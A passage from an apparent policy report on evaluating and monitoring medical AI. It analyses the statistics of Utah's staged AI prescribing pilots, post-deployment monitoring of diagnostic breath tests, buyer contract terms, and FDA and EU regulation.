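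ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the program's stages, based on the company's account. Two doctors independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describe the third-stage review as weekly, not monthly.

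To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can't start before 28 December 2026.

The design has much in common with the plan for the breath test, and acne is a sensible place to start because mistakes rarely do serious harm. But 100 patients can't show that errors are rare. Suppose the software makes a mistake in 3% of cases. The chance that the first 100 cases contain none is:

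(1 − 0.03)^100 = 0.048

A 3% error rate would produce a perfect record over 100 cases about one time in 21. With the stricter 2.5% limit used for the breath tests, the error rate could be as high as 3.6%. After 500 cases without a mistake, the 3% and 3.6% figures fall to 0.6% and 0.7%.

Nolla can disagree in five cases out of 100 and still meet the 95% agreement requirement. Software with a true agreement rate of 93% would meet it about 29% of the time. The condition on serious adverse events is stricter in principle but can detect only common ones. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such case among 500 patients would be about 61%.

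Agreement is also a weaker standard than being right. In the first stage, as the company describes it, doctors review a prescription the software has already written. People tend to accept a reasonable suggestion, and if the doctors rely on the same photographs and answers as the software, they will share any mistake that only an in-person examination would reveal. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. Its chief medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but more cases do not remove the bias toward agreement. The doctors could instead choose a treatment before seeing the software's choice, and a dermatologist could examine a random sample of patients in person.

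Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage and doctors check 100. If ten of the 1,000 are wrong, the sample has about a 35% chance of missing all of them. The sample is better at detecting a general decline. Suppose doctors normally disagree with 2% of prescriptions and the state investigates whenever a month's sample contains five or more disagreements. That rule would cause a false alarm about one month in 20. If disagreement rose to 6%, it would have a 72% chance of triggering an investigation in the first month. Reviewing every side effect and escalation covers some of the rarer harms that the sample misses.

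### Who could stop an earlier pilot

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers renewals of medicines a doctor has already prescribed. On 20 April the state's medical licensing board wrote a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's article *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), confirms that 11 of the 14 members signed the letter.

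The board had medical expertise but could only make a recommendation. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) lets either the office or the company end the pilot at any time and for any reason. The office's director can therefore act quickly, but the office exists partly to encourage new uses of AI. A better arrangement would let the medical board pause a pilot for a few weeks while the office examined the board's objections.

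After about three months, Utah's Doctronic pilot was still in its first stage, in which a licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where the software and the doctors disagreed, the company rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Measuring safety first is reasonable, but the state may have to decide about wider use with far more evidence on safety than on benefit.

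### Monitoring when the diagnosis comes late

A hospital can measure sensitivity only if it knows who is ill. When a patient is not given a colonoscopy because the breath test was negative, a missed cancer may not be found for months or years, and if the patient has moved away, the hospital may never learn of it.

Staff can still monitor a lot from the first day, including the sensors' response to a reference gas, the room air, the number of failed breaths and the spread of scores at each site. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate. But these figures can stay stable while the test gets worse at detecting disease. If the bowel cancer test works as planned, about 522 of every 1,000 people will test positive, most of them without cancer. If sensitivity then fell from 95% to 50%, about 500 would test positive. Chance alone can move that number by about 30 in either direction,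 so the test could miss half of all cancers without a noticeable change in the number of positive results.

A fall in specificity is much easier to see. If it dropped from 50% to 30%, positive results would rise to about 712 per 1,000, because most of the people tested don't have cancer.

To detect a fall in sensitivity, the hospital has to check some of the people who test negative, which is the purpose of the random 10% in the last stage of the plan. If the test works as planned, this sample contains about 48 people for every 1,000 tested, and the chance of a false alarm, meaning two or more cancers among them, is about 3%. If sensitivity had fallen to 50%, the chance of finding two or more would be about 71%. A fall to 90% would probably go unnoticed for years.

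Examining the sample requires about a tenth of the colonoscopies that the test would otherwise avoid. Some patients will refuse an examination after a negative result, and if they are healthier or sicker than the rest, the estimate will be biased. The hospital should tell patients about the sample before they take the breath test.

Other records can sometimes substitute for a confirmed diagnosis. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes ACR Assess-AI, a system that monitors medical imaging AI at several healthcare facilities. It extracts a likely diagnosis from each radiologist's report and compares it with the model's output, and clinical staff can review the disagreements. This method depends on a radiologist reading the scan anyway, so it can't be used for a test that removes the need for a second opinion. It also works less well if the radiologist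 has seen the model's output first.

The hospital can also link its results to a cancer registry and count the people diagnosed with cancer within, say, two years of a negative breath test. This catches cancers that the random sample misses and can confirm that the test was safe, but by then thousands more people may have relied on it. The hospital can use the random sample to stop an unsafe test earlier.

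### What a buyer's contract should include

Monitoring a test requires data. The buyer has the most power to demand that data before signing the contract, rather than later in a dispute like the one over the SpiroNose.

A contract for a diagnostic AI system should give the buyer:

- the raw readings, score and software version for every test, delivered as the tests take place
- the right to compare the system with a reference test and publish the result
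- notice of every software change, and the right to refuse it
- the right to suspend use immediately, without a penalty
- payment that depends on passing each stage of release

The raw readings matter most, because an outside analyst who has only positive and negative results can see that the test has failed but will struggle to learn why.

Utah's agreements contain some of these terms. Each month, Doctronic must report how often its software agreed with doctors and provide excerpts from a random sample of cases. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), the contract with Nolla, lets state-vetted auditors receive data for statistical checks, with individual patients' data de-identified. It also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, which gives the company a financial reason to find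 errors early. The state could strengthen such terms by drawing the random sample itself, because a company that chooses which cases to send can leave out unfavorable ones.

### What American and European rules require

In the United States, the FDA reviews most new diagnostic devices that carry more than a low risk before companies can sell them. A company usually has to show either that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale or that there is reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness. Companies can sometimes meet either standard without a study at hospitals that took no part in development. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended testing AI devices on data independent of the training data and representative of the intended patients. Such guidance doesn't bind companies, but ignoring it makes approval harder.

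A company generally needs a new FDA review before making a change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. But since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company describes in advance what it will change, how it will test the new version and what result it must achieve, and can then make those changes without another review. This approach depends on the quality of the tests in the plan, because a company that checks every update on the same data will gradually fit its model to that data.

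After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, usually within 30 days. The FDA can also order further studies of some devices. But there is no general duty to measure sensitivity at every hospital, and a manufacturer can't report a missed cancer that nobody has connected to the test.

It is unclear how these rules apply to prescribing software. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed FDA review. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the FDA had declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot, saying it fell outside the agency's authority. If neither the state nor the FDA examines the accuracy evidence in depth, the decision to deploy depends mostly on the company's own tests.

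The European Union's current rules have applied to medical devices since May 2021, and a parallel set has applied to laboratory diagnostics since May 2022. Manufacturers must support their claims with clinical evidence and keep collecting it after sale. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if someone dies. If an outside body has certified the device, that body must approve changes that could affect safety or performance. These rules require more continuous monitoring than the American ones, but both leave room for judgement about how many hospitals a study needs.

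The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for AI in devices that need outside certification. Manufacturers must use test data that suit the place and people their system is intended for. Hospitals must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, much like the named person in the release plan. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, and a month later it proposed that most of them should not apply directly to medical devices. On either timetable, the duties did not yet bind manufacturers in December 2026.

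A test can therefore be sold legally in both markets without having passed an evaluation at a hospital like the buyer's, so the buyer has to ask for evidence of one.

### Whether strict testing costs more than it saves

People who want faster approval point out that waiting also harms patients. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, told KSL that the state has too few health workers, long waiting times and high prices. Nolla's medical adviser argued that dermatologists who see fewer acne patients have more time for melanoma. A safe test helps nobody during an extra year in trials, and the people it would have helped rarely know what they missed.

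*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing but want standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. One reason to demand even more of software is that a fault in a program affects everyone who uses it, not just some of one doctor's patients.

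The harm from waiting, and from deploying too soon, depends on the test. In the bowel cancer example, silent running delays the benefit for 2,840 people. If the test works as planned, about 1,350 of them have a colonoscopy they could have avoided. If it is as inaccurate as the Aeonose was in van Riswijk's study, using it on those people straight away would miss about 86 of their 142 cancers. A colonoscopy is unpleasant and occasionally causes injury, but few people would accept 86 missed cancers to avoid 1,350 colonoscopies unless they were almost certain that the test worked, and the record of breath tests on new patients does not justify that certainty.

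The objection is stronger for rare diseases. Janssens and colleagues needed about three years to recruit 47 people with mesothelioma, so finding 142 at the same rate would take more than nine. Requiring that many cases would in effect ban the test. Hospitals can recruit together or use the test in a way that needs less evidence. If a positive result only adds a scan and a negative result does not cancel any other tests or care, a missed case leaves the patient no worse off than without the test, as long as nobody treats the negative result as reassurance. The main risk is then unnecessary scans, and a study can measure false positives quickly because people without the disease are easy to find.

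An emergency also affects the decision to deploy, because existing tests to compare with the new one may be scarce or unavailable. A poor test may then be better than none if people who test negative keep taking precautions. Even so, a health service can give both tests to the first few hundred people at each site while it installs the remaining devices, which delays the rollout by days or weeks.
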